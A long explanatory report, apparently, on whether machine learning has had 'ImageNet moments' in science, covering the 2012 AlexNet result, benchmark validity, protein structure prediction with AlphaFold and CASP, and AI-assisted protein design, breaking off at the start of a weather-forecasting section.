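# The "ImageNet moment" argument for science: where machine learning has changed scientific fields and where it has not

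## What happened at ImageNet, and what the comparison claims

An "ImageNet moment" is the point at which a learned method beats a field's established methods on a shared test so clearly that the field changes how it works. A learned method gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that people wrote. The name comes from computer vision, the study of how computers extract information from images. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within two years almost every entrant was using the same kind of method. People have since announced such moments in many sciences. The best-known claim concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Judging these claims requires a fairly exact account of what happened in computer vision, because the contest win alone explains less of the change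 there than people usually suggest.

### The database and the contest

ImageNet is a database of photographs. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University led the project, which released its first version in 2009. By August 2014 the database held 14,197,122 pictures, sorted into 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Software gathered candidate pictures from web searches, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, confirmed or rejected the proposed label for each. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

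The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017 on a much smaller collection. The 2012 edition had 1,431,167 pictures in 1,000 classes, according to the organisers' paper of the same name (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants received about 1.2 million of these with labels as a training set, from which their programs learned, and another 50,000 on which to check their progress. The organisers released the last 100,000 pictures, the test set, but kept the labels secret, and a server scored the entrants' predictions. This is a blind test, because no entrant knows the answers. It measures generalisation, which is how well a program copes with cases beyond those it learned from.

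The score was the "top-5 error", the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. If the label was "miniature schnauzer", a program that included that breed in its five guesses got the picture right, whatever the other four were.

The arrangement was older than ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded a good deal of artificial intelligence research that promised too much. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s DARPA stopped relying on such promises and began to fund work on narrow, scored problems, a method usually called the common task framework. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia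 and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts, following the statistician David Donoho: public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who alone holds the test data and reports the scores. A fixed task with fixed data and a score is called a benchmark.

Kutz and colleagues also show why independent evaluation matters. They trained one small neural network 1,000 times to fit a simple curve, changing only the random starting point, then measured its error over a wider range than the training data covered. The runs fitted the training data about equally well, but their errors on the wider range varied from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67. Researchers who evaluate their own models could report only the run with the lowest error, perhaps without meaning to mislead.

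### What AlexNet did

In 2010 and 2011 the winning programs worked in two stages. Hand-designed procedures turned a picture into a list of measurements, such as the edges and colours in each small patch. A statistical method then learned to use those measurements to tell the 1,000 classes apart. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned both stages together, straight from the pixels.

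AlexNet is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after setting negative sums to zero. The last layer gives a score for every class. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. Training consists of putting in a labelled picture, comparing the scores with the correct label, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through a million pictures, the network can recognise objects such as schnauzers. A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from. AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning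 that they applied one small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the network could recognise a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else.

In 2012 AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo that used hand-designed measurements, had 26.2%, and the next two teams finished within a percentage point of that. A second AlexNet entry, which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, reached 15.3%. Accounts of the margin therefore differ, with some giving about 10 percentage points for the standard data and others about 11 for the entry with extra pictures. The gap is too large to be explained by chance. For the 100,000 test pictures, Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's standard entry and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

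The winning error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last two come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers changed some of the classes before 2012, so the first two figures are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed measurements | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed measurements | 25.8% |
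| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Deep neural network | 2.25% |

For comparison, a person who had practised for about 20 hours had an error rate of just over 5%, and another with only a few hours' practice had one of 12%. These figures come from *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019), which also explains the timing of the win. Many of the main ideas behind neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1990s, but computers then could train them only on toy problems. By the late 2000s, researchers had learned to use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for drawing images on screens, for general calculation. GPUs can do many multiplications at once, and training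 a network consists largely of multiplications.

The contest's record suggests that the data, the chips and the network each needed the other two. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 had just as many pictures but used hand-designed measurements, and the winning error fell by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. A University of Amsterdam team trained its classifier on a GPU in 2011, but it also used hand-designed measurements, and its error on the main task was 31.0%. A network with 60 million weights needs a great many examples, or it will memorise its training pictures and fail on new ones. PASCAL VOC, the leading earlier contest, offered only 19,737 pictures in 20 classes in 2010.

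### Adoption and reuse

AlexNet was the only neural network in the 2012 contest, according to Dean. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all used them. Older methods lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program must also draw a box around every object it names. The 2013 detection winner still relied on hand-designed colour measurements and used a network only to adjust the scores. By 2014, the leading entries in all three of the contest's tasks depended on networks.

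Researchers also reused AlexNet and its successors outside the contest, as Sebastian Ruder, a specialist in natural language processing (NLP), described in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018). They found that they could take a network trained on ImageNet and train it a little further on a different task for which they had few pictures. The first stage is called "pretraining" and the second "fine-tuning". This works, roughly, because the early layers come to respond to edges and simple textures, which matter in almost any picture, while only the last layers are specific to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In 2014, one group got good results with as little as one example per category. Networks pretrained on ImageNet went on to set records in detecting objects, outlining them pixel by pixel, estimating human poses and recognising actions in video. By 2018, most vision projects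 started with a pretrained network of this kind.

### Four earlier wins that changed little

Deep networks had already won fair tests before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, as Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. Between May 2011 and September 2012, a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer vision contests in a row with a deep convolutional network, the last of them weeks before the ImageNet result. The four tasks, listed on the group's page *2012*, were reading handwritten Chinese, recognising traffic signs, dividing images into regions, and finding dividing cells in large images of breast tissue. The group's program ran on graphics chips, as AlexNet did. These victories had nothing like the same effect, so winning a fair test does not by itself explain why the field followed AlexNet. Matthew Zeiler, who won the ImageNet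 contest in 2013, recalled promising results in speech recognition from the same period that also failed to catch on publicly.

To explain why this win counted when the others did not, Dotan and Milli start with ImageNet's size. With 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, it looked like a sample of vision as a whole, so success on it raised hopes of success elsewhere. A traffic-sign contest was unlikely to raise such hopes. Sutskever later said that doing really well on ImageNet had clearly meant being able to solve image recognition. At the time, this was a hope that hardly anyone had tested.

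Dotan and Milli also argue that the field changed its measure of success along with its method. When ImageNet first appeared, sceptics asked what use thousands of categories were when programs could not yet recognise one object well. After 2012, researchers came to take large datasets and computing power for granted. The computation behind leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012; afterwards, by OpenAI's estimate, it doubled every three to four months. Deep networks do best when data and computation are both plentiful, while other methods often do better when data are scarce. Comparing methods with plentiful data and computation therefore partly decides the result in advance. The field has also accepted greater energy use, less privacy and dependence on rich companies, which a researcher with other priorities might not have accepted. Dotan and Milli conclude that the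 2012 result does not straightforwardly show deep learning to be the better method.

The historical half of this argument seems right, but its evidence is mostly what participants remembered, and the earlier wins may well have made some specialists readier to believe the 2012 result. The other half is weaker than it looks, because networks were not useful only to people with a million pictures. Pretraining carried much of their advantage over to tasks with very few, although somebody still had to pay for the expensive first round of training.

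### What a score can show

Freiesleben and Zezulka have since carefully examined the hope that ImageNet stood for vision as a whole. They treat a benchmark as psychologists treat an intelligence test. The score is a measurement, and each conclusion drawn from it needs checkable assumptions. Concluding from a low ImageNet error that "this program is good at classifying images" takes three steps.

The first goes from the test pictures to new pictures of the same kind. Researchers had used the same data for years and might have ended up tuning their programs to its quirks. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Well-known programs did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate programs. If years of tuning had caused the drop, it should have been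 at least as large for the newer programs. A small difference in how the two sets of pictures were collected is therefore a more likely explanation.

Networks also keep roughly the same ranking on other collections of images, though their error rates change. In a comparison of 16 networks, the ranking on other classification tasks was almost the same as on ImageNet. On collections built as alternatives to ImageNet, networks had much higher error rates but ranked in much the same order. Error rates can also rise sharply when images are slightly corrupted.

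The final step extends the claim to image classification in general, and it depends on the labels and the scoring rule making sense, which they sometimes do not. A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. One that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, though all five guesses may be sensible for a dog in a street. The labels also contain errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that nearly a quarter of the training pictures labelled "tiger cat" seem to show tigers, and that the "canoe" pictures in the validation set are all of kayaks. They estimate that 15% to 21% of validation pictures contain objects from more than one class, although each picture has a single label. When the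 winning error rate is near 2%, faults like these could account for a fair share of the remaining errors.

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as a guide to which method is better, but not to how often a method will be wrong outside ImageNet. The ranking may be enough for engineers choosing a method. It is less likely to be enough for scientists, because anyone planning an experiment around a prediction needs to know how often such predictions fail.

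### How the phrase spread, and its two meanings

As the story of 2012 became well known, people began comparing other advances to it. Kisel and colleagues note that researchers in other parts of machine learning now call any groundbreaking development an "ImageNet moment", and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) records "AlexNet moment" as a common name for the original event. People who make the comparison do not all mean the same thing by it.

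Ruder's influential 2018 article announced an ImageNet moment for natural-language processing (NLP), the processing of human language by computer, though not because of a contest victory. Until then, NLP programs had usually started from pretrained lists of numbers representing single words. These filled only the first layer of a network, and researchers had to train all the other layers from scratch for each task. With three new systems, ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's transformer, researchers instead trained a whole network to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text and then used it for other tasks, such as classifying texts or answering questions. Several of ELMo's results were 10% to 20% better than the previous best. Ruder predicted that within a year people in NLP would routinely download pretrained language models, just as people in vision downloaded networks trained on ImageNet.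 He used "ImageNet moment" to mean the arrival of a reusable starting point. Such a starting point is now called a foundation model, which is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

The phrase's other meaning refers to the contest, in which a learned method wins a shared test by a wide margin and specialists switch to it. In vision, the decisive win and the reusable network came from the same program within a couple of years, which is probably why people seldom distinguish the two. But a program may win its field's main contest and be useless for anything else, and a pretrained model may spread widely without ever beating the established methods on a test that the whole field accepts.

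Scientists have used the phrase even more loosely. *Machine Learning and Big Scientific Data* (Hey, Butler and colleagues, 2019) describes an "ImageNet moment" in materials science, meaning the sudden availability of large public databases of calculated material properties. The equivalent in computer vision is the release of the ImageNet database in 2009, three years before anyone achieved a decisive win with it.

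### Five tests

To keep these meanings apart, this report applies the same five tests to each of the seven cases that follow. The tests were devised for this report from the vision case and have no official standing in any field.

| Test | What it requires | Vision's record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data and test | A common dataset and a common scored task that the whole field accepts | The ImageNet contest, with secret test labels |
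| Clear win | A learned method beats the best established method by a large margin on data it has not seen | 16.4% error against 26.2% in 2012 |
| Adoption | Most specialists in the field switch to the new method within a few years | One team in 2012, almost all of 36 teams in 2014 |
| Transfer | The winning model or method also works, with little change, on tasks it was not built for | Detection, outlining, body pose and video |
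| Use | Results outside the benchmark come to depend on the method | Commercial image recognition; early work in medicine |

The first three tests describe the contest, and transfer is what Ruder had in mind. The test of use is included because, as the work on validity showed, a good score guarantees little about performance elsewhere. Vision passes this test, though most easily in commerce. Dean, writing from inside Google, reports that image classification and speech recognition needed so much computation that the company designed its own chips to run neural networks. Dean also lists programs that check eye photographs for diabetic damage, tissue slides for breast cancer and chest scans for lung cancer, and in 2019 called these early signs.

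A clear win also depends on the baseline, the older or simpler method against which researchers measure the new one. AlexNet's baselines were the best efforts of rival teams trying to win the same contest. Many sciences have no such contest. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) describes scientific benchmarks as siloed and lacking common standards, and *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists weak baselines as one result of this lack. Kutz and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is habit, since physicists and engineers start from equations derived from general principles and tested against data, and a contest between programs that only fit data looks foreign to them.

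A deeper difference is that science often has to extrapolate to conditions nobody has observed, as engineers did when they used the laws of gravitation to plan a landing on the Moon. Kutz and colleagues observe that the successes in vision and speech rest on interpolation, because with enough pictures, almost any new picture lies close to some the network has seen. A learned method could therefore win a scientific benchmark as clearly as AlexNet won its contest and still fail in the cases that matter most to scientists. In protein structure, at least, researchers have tested their methods against one another in a common challenge since 1994, sixteen years before the first ImageNet contest.

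## Protein structure prediction

That challenge is to predict a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things use about twenty kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds, usually within milliseconds to seconds, into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A 1961 refolding experiment by Christian Anfinsen showed that, with some important exceptions, the order of the amino acids fixes the shape. It should therefore be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence, which is much easier to obtain.

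Predicting a protein's structure from physics alone is very hard. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 residues trying shapes at random would need around 10⁵² years to find the right one. Real proteins do not search at random, and a computer can imitate their folding by simulating the forces between atoms, but such simulations have folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 residues.

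Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein and, more recently, with electron microscopes (cryo-EM). A single structure takes months to years, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Researchers deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which had about 175,000 entries in 2021. These covered around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions. The archive was about a seventh the size of the ImageNet contest's training set, and each entry had taken far more work to produce than a labelled photograph.

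### A blind test every two years

Early programs for predicting protein structure performed poorly. They tended to fall short of published claims when other scientists tried them on other proteins, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020). John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to bring more rigour to the field. CASP's format has since been a model for other contests, including one in cell biology.

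Every two years, CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out or will soon work out, but have not made public. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return their predicted structures. Independent assessors, who do not know which team made which prediction, compare the predictions with the measured structures. The 14th round, in 2020, drew 97 research groups, which tested 215 methods and sent in more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers sort the targets by difficulty. The easiest have close relatives of known structure, which a program can use as templates. The hardest, in a category called "free modelling", have no detectable relatives of known structure.

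Protein structure prediction therefore meets the criterion of shared data and a shared task, arguably more convincingly than vision did. Researchers reused the same ImageNet pictures for years, but every CASP round uses new proteins, so nobody can tune a program to the test proteins over time.

CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far one particular carbon atom in each residue lies from its measured position. It then averages the percentages of residues that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60% of the residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 92% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83.

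Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who has competed in CASP, gives rules of thumb for interpreting the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall fold scores about 50, and one that also gets the small details right scores above 90. Experiments have errors too, so even a perfect program is very unlikely to score 100.

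### Learning from related sequences

Scores in the hardest category barely moved for about ten years before 2012. The progress that followed came from comparing the same protein across many species. *CASP14* (2020), a conference account by a doctoral student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, gives the example of a negatively charged amino acid that sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, although the two are far apart along the chain. Their attraction helps hold the shape together. If a mutation makes the first one positive, the two repel each other, and evolution will favour a second mutation that makes the other negative. Biologists can therefore line up related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for positions that tend to change together, because these are probably in contact.

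The signal is noisy, and deep learning proved good at cleaning it up. Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist in Chicago, led the group that developed the first major version of this approach before the 2016 round. They used deep convolutional networks, the same general kind as AlexNet. The network took in the whole table of paired signals at once, much like an image, and produced a more accurate map of which residues touch. In 2016 the best median GDT in the hardest category was about 40.

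DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, assigned a probability to each possible distance between each pair of residues. A second step, which involved no learning, adjusted the chain to fit the predicted distances as closely as possible. Xu was independently working on distances. AlphaFold reached a median GDT of 68.5 over all targets and 58.9 in the hardest category.

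AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), called the improvement at CASP13 "roughly two CASPs in one", meaning that the best score had risen about twice as much as in other recent rounds. CASP also ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions lies above the average. In the hardest category, AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the runner-up 36.6, according to the review *Before and after AlphaFold2*. By 2020, several groups had overtaken the 2018 program.

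### How AlphaFold 2 works

For the 2020 round, DeepMind dropped this design and built AlphaFold 2, a single network that goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms. Earlier networks predicted contacts or distances, and these predictions could contradict one another. For example, a network could predict that residue A is 4 Å from B, B is 4 Å from C, and A is 20 Å from C, which is impossible. Training adjusts every part of AlphaFold 2 to improve the final structure, so the network has to resolve such contradictions itself. Jumper and colleagues describe the network's steps.

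The program first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for related proteins of known structure, though it can do without them. It then uses this material to set up two tables. One has a row for every sequence and a column for every residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues in the target protein, which holds the network's current information about their relative positions.

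The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, improves these tables in 48 successive blocks. It relies on attention, a technique from machine translation that lets a network learn which parts of its input should affect which others. For each item, such as a residue, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query roughly represents what information would be useful for that residue, and the key represents what information another residue can provide. The network compares each query with all the keys, and the better the match, the more of the other residue's value it passes along. A convolutional network mostly mixes information between neighbours, which suits photographs. Attention suits proteins better because residues that are far apart along the chain often end up touching.

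Within each block, the two tables also update each other. Positions that change together in the sequences alter the entries for pairs, and the pair entries then influence which parts of the sequences receive attention. Another operation takes three residues at a time and uses the entries for two of the pairs to update the entry for the third pair, which pushes the table towards distances that are physically possible.

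The second main part, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate piece and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way, then moves and turns them over several rounds. Nothing forces neighbouring residues to stay joined at this stage, so the module can adjust every part of the protein at once without dragging the rest of the chain along. It also works out the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. The program then feeds its result back into the network and repeats the process three times.

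Finally, the network estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. It uses a second measure of accuracy, the local distance difference test, which *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* defines. The test covers all pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure, and its score is the average of the shares whose predicted distances are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A new protein has no measured structure to compare with, so a small extra network, trained on proteins with known structures, predicts the score for each residue. DeepMind labels a predicted score of 90 or more "very high" confidence and one below 50 "very low". Jumper and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. This is high enough to be useful, though some confident predictions will still be wrong.

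The training data came mainly from the Protein Data Bank. To get more, DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate.

Physics plays a smaller part in structure prediction than many specialists had expected. DeepMind built some knowledge of geometry into its network, but it uses a conventional physical model only at the very end, to separate atoms that are too close together, and this step does not improve the score. In 2008, CASP had added a category for refining structures, assuming that physical simulation would be essential for getting every atom right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption was probably wrong.

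### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4 over all targets and 87 in the hardest category.

| Round | Median GDT, all targets | Median GDT, hardest category |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, best entry | – | about 40 |
| 2018, AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

Moult told *Nature* that on moderately difficult targets, the best of the other teams typically scored 75 and AlphaFold 2 scored around 90. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. Other groups outscored it on only four targets. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) reports that in CASP's ranking by standard deviations, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 and the second-place team, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had 92.1.

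AlQuraishi had worried that the year's proteins might have been unusually easy, but the organisers found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on 3,144 chains that were newer than its training data and had no close template in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, larger than in the contest, but they scored whole chains, which are harder to get right than the separate sections that CASP scores.

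AlphaFold 2 passes the test of a clear win. Only five of its predictions scored below 70. Three of these were for proteins in larger complexes, where the other members can pull a chain into a different shape, and CASP had not told the entrants about the rest of the complex. Laboratories had measured the other two proteins by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which tends to give less exact structures. For one of these, the best predictions agreed better with the raw measurements than the laboratory's own structure did.

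### The dispute over the label

The comparison with ImageNet dates from the day of the announcement, 30 November 2020, and seems to have started at DeepMind. Synced's *'Biology's ImageNet Moment'* (2020) credits the phrase to Oriol Vinyals, a research scientist there and later a co-author of the AlphaFold 2 paper.

Within days, AlQuraishi rejected the comparison of AlphaFold 2 to the ImageNet moment. He took that moment to be the first time deep learning beat conventional methods at image recognition and made the field take notice. He considered Xu's 2016 work the closest equivalent in protein structure prediction. He saw AlphaFold 2 as a much bigger advance, as if an image recognition program as accurate as those of 2020 had entered the 2012 ImageNet contest.

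The history partly supports this. By 2018 deep learning was already widespread among the methods that compare related sequences, and in 2020 about half of the teams mentioned it in their summaries. AlphaFold 2 therefore did not introduce deep learning to its field the way AlexNet more or less did in vision. But Xu's work received little publicity. By AlQuraishi's own account, the gains of 2016 were about as large as those of 2018, but they made few if any headlines. The switch to deep learning also took longer than in vision, where it took two years.

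The claim about size is harder to judge, because the two contests measure different things. As a rough comparison, AlexNet's error rate was 37% lower than the runner-up's, and AlphaFold 2's median error in ångströms was 66% lower than its runner-up's. A 66% cut in 2012 would have meant an ImageNet error of about 9%, which the winners reached between 2013 and 2014. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of AlexNet, but by a year or two of progress in computer vision rather than eight. AlQuraishi's comparison better describes how surprising the result was. In 2018, AlQuraishi did not expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s.

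If an ImageNet moment is a win so clear that researchers change how they work, then Vinyals's label fits AlphaFold 2 better than it fits Xu's work. The label is misleading in one respect, because AlexNet started a run of rapid improvement, whereas AlphaFold 2 left little room for improvement on single proteins. AlQuraishi suspected that many researchers would leave the field, and the Oxford student wrote about possibly having to find a new topic.

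### Adoption and use

Specialists quickly adopted AlphaFold. CASP (2026) attributes the large increase in accuracy for protein complexes in the 2022 round mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 during the 2024 round, and many groups worked it into their entries before the round ended. For 2026, the organisers arranged for entrants to receive large sets of structures made with AlphaFold, which they could use as a starting point.

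Outside the contest, biologists can look up predictions in a free public database. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of how researchers model smell and taste receptors, notes that the database covers the full protein sets of 48 organisms and most of Swiss-Prot, a major catalogue of proteins. When Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, which had predicted the structures of virtually all of the 200 million proteins then known. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, by Callaway and Naddaf, described an even larger open collection made with a newer program, ESMFold2.

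User numbers show that people find the predictions worth looking at, but not that their results depend on them. Some of the laboratories that supplied proteins for the 2020 round provide better evidence. Andrei Lupas, of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, had spent a decade on one bacterial protein. His laboratory had X-ray data, but turning such data into a structure requires some idea of the shape beforehand. AlphaFold 2's prediction supplied it, and the team had the structure in half an hour. Henning Tidow's group had worked on another protein for about two years and solved its structure within hours using the prediction. Osnat Herzberg's group found a mistake in its own structure by comparing it with a prediction. These cases show experiments depending on the method, as the test of use requires. They are early successes that people chose to report at a conference, so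 they do not show how much time the average laboratory saves. In all three cases, researchers used the prediction together with laboratory measurements, not in place of them.

### Where prediction still fails

Little work remains on predicting the overall fold of single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, found that the entrants had not missed the fold of any target. They still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular stretches, and chains that change shape when they interact with other chains.

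Most proteins work in groups, however, and predictions of these complexes have improved less consistently. Progress was small in 2020 and large in 2022, but the organisers say the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau". They describe immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, as a major area of failure. One likely reason is that an antibody develops within a single person or animal, so it and its target have no long shared history of paired mutations for a program to learn from. Predictions of how small drug molecules bind to proteins also often fall short of experimental accuracy.

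Proteins with few known relatives are hard to predict for a similar reason. The organisers still list proteins from viruses and parasites among the critical weaknesses of current methods. The problem looked less serious in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on ORF8, a coronavirus protein, using only a few dozen related sequences.

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into shapes, and some researchers have claimed that deep learning has solved the problem of predicting them. In the 2024 round and a follow-up contest, deep learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was available. The Protein Data Bank happens to cover the range of protein folds well enough to train a program like AlphaFold 2, but in 2021 Bouatta and colleagues doubted whether the same approach would work for RNA.

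Motion poses a different kind of difficulty, because many proteins switch between several shapes and some have no fixed shape. Most structures in the Protein Data Bank come from crystals, so Bouatta and colleagues suggest thinking of AlphaFold 2 as a predictor of the shape a protein would take in conditions where it is likely to crystallise. AlphaFold 2 also does not describe how the chain folds into that shape, which remains an open scientific problem.

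CASP designed its 2026 round around these weak points, with separate categories for immune complexes, RNA and DNA, and proteins with several shapes. The organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of the structures they produce. Mao and Yang give rankings but no scores, and a team can come first in a category where every team does badly, so it is not yet clear from their article whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

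### Language models and proteins

Programs can also learn about proteins from sequences alone. A protein language model trains on large numbers of sequences by predicting missing amino acids, much as an ordinary language model predicts words. To do this well, it must learn which positions depend on one another, the same patterns that reveal contacts. AlphaFold 2's training included a task of this kind.

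General-purpose models now have some of this ability too. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave several of them the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed every open protein language model in the comparison, but it could not predict the next amino acid when Tu shuffled the sequences. The latest Claude models could also do the task with 56 proteins first made public in August 2026, after the models were trained, so memory of particular proteins cannot be the whole explanation.

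In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 general-purpose coding agents on targets from the 2024 CASP round and barred them from using specialised neural networks. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent averaged a GDT of 56.9, roughly the level at which the overall fold is right. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, barely above a random guess. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3's score where a closely related structure was available, but scored less than half as much where there was none. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (2026), Ouyang is sceptical that such models will replace specialised ones. Specialised programs are still well ahead on the proteins that are hardest to predict.

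### From prediction to design

Protein design reverses the problem by starting with a job, such as sticking tightly to a particular molecule in the body, and looking for a sequence that will do it. Proteins designed to stick in this way are called binders and can be starting points for drugs. In a common procedure, one program proposes a shape that would fit the target, a second finds sequences that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks whether they would fold and fit. Researchers then test only the best-scoring designs in the laboratory.

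In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* described a test in which Claude designed binders for 15 targets. Claude succeeded with 14, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs bound. Such work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialised programs that protein designers already use every day, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN, and following a very long prompt on how to conduct a design campaign. It did not work from its own knowledge of proteins. The run took 12,500 hours on H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more.

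Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes Claude's advantage over people with the same tools to ESMFold2, which the prompt specified for scoring the designs. Wilke relies on an analysis by Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer, and nobody seems to have repeated the run with a different predictor. If the explanation is right, it is good evidence that structure prediction models transfer to the reverse task of protein design. It would also ease a doubt raised by Bouatta and colleagues (2021), who suggested that AlphaFold 2 might not work well on proteins designed by people because these have few natural relatives.

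Methods from protein structure prediction have thus carried over further to design than to RNA, and they are becoming faster to run. In September 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* reported that Claude had sped up more than 30 open programs for predicting and designing biological molecules about fourfold on average. Anthropic also announced a design competition with Adaptyv Bio that will test more than 5,000 designs in the laboratory.

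## Weather forecasting

Learned weather programs had a much stronger baseline to beat than AlphaFold 2 did, because physical simulation had never come close to solving protein structure. Physics-based weather programs had given useful forecasts several days ahead for decades, and were still improving when learned programs began to beat them in the early 2020s. Major forecasting agencies have used learned programs since 2025, but they still run the physics-based ones.

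### How a physics-based forecast works

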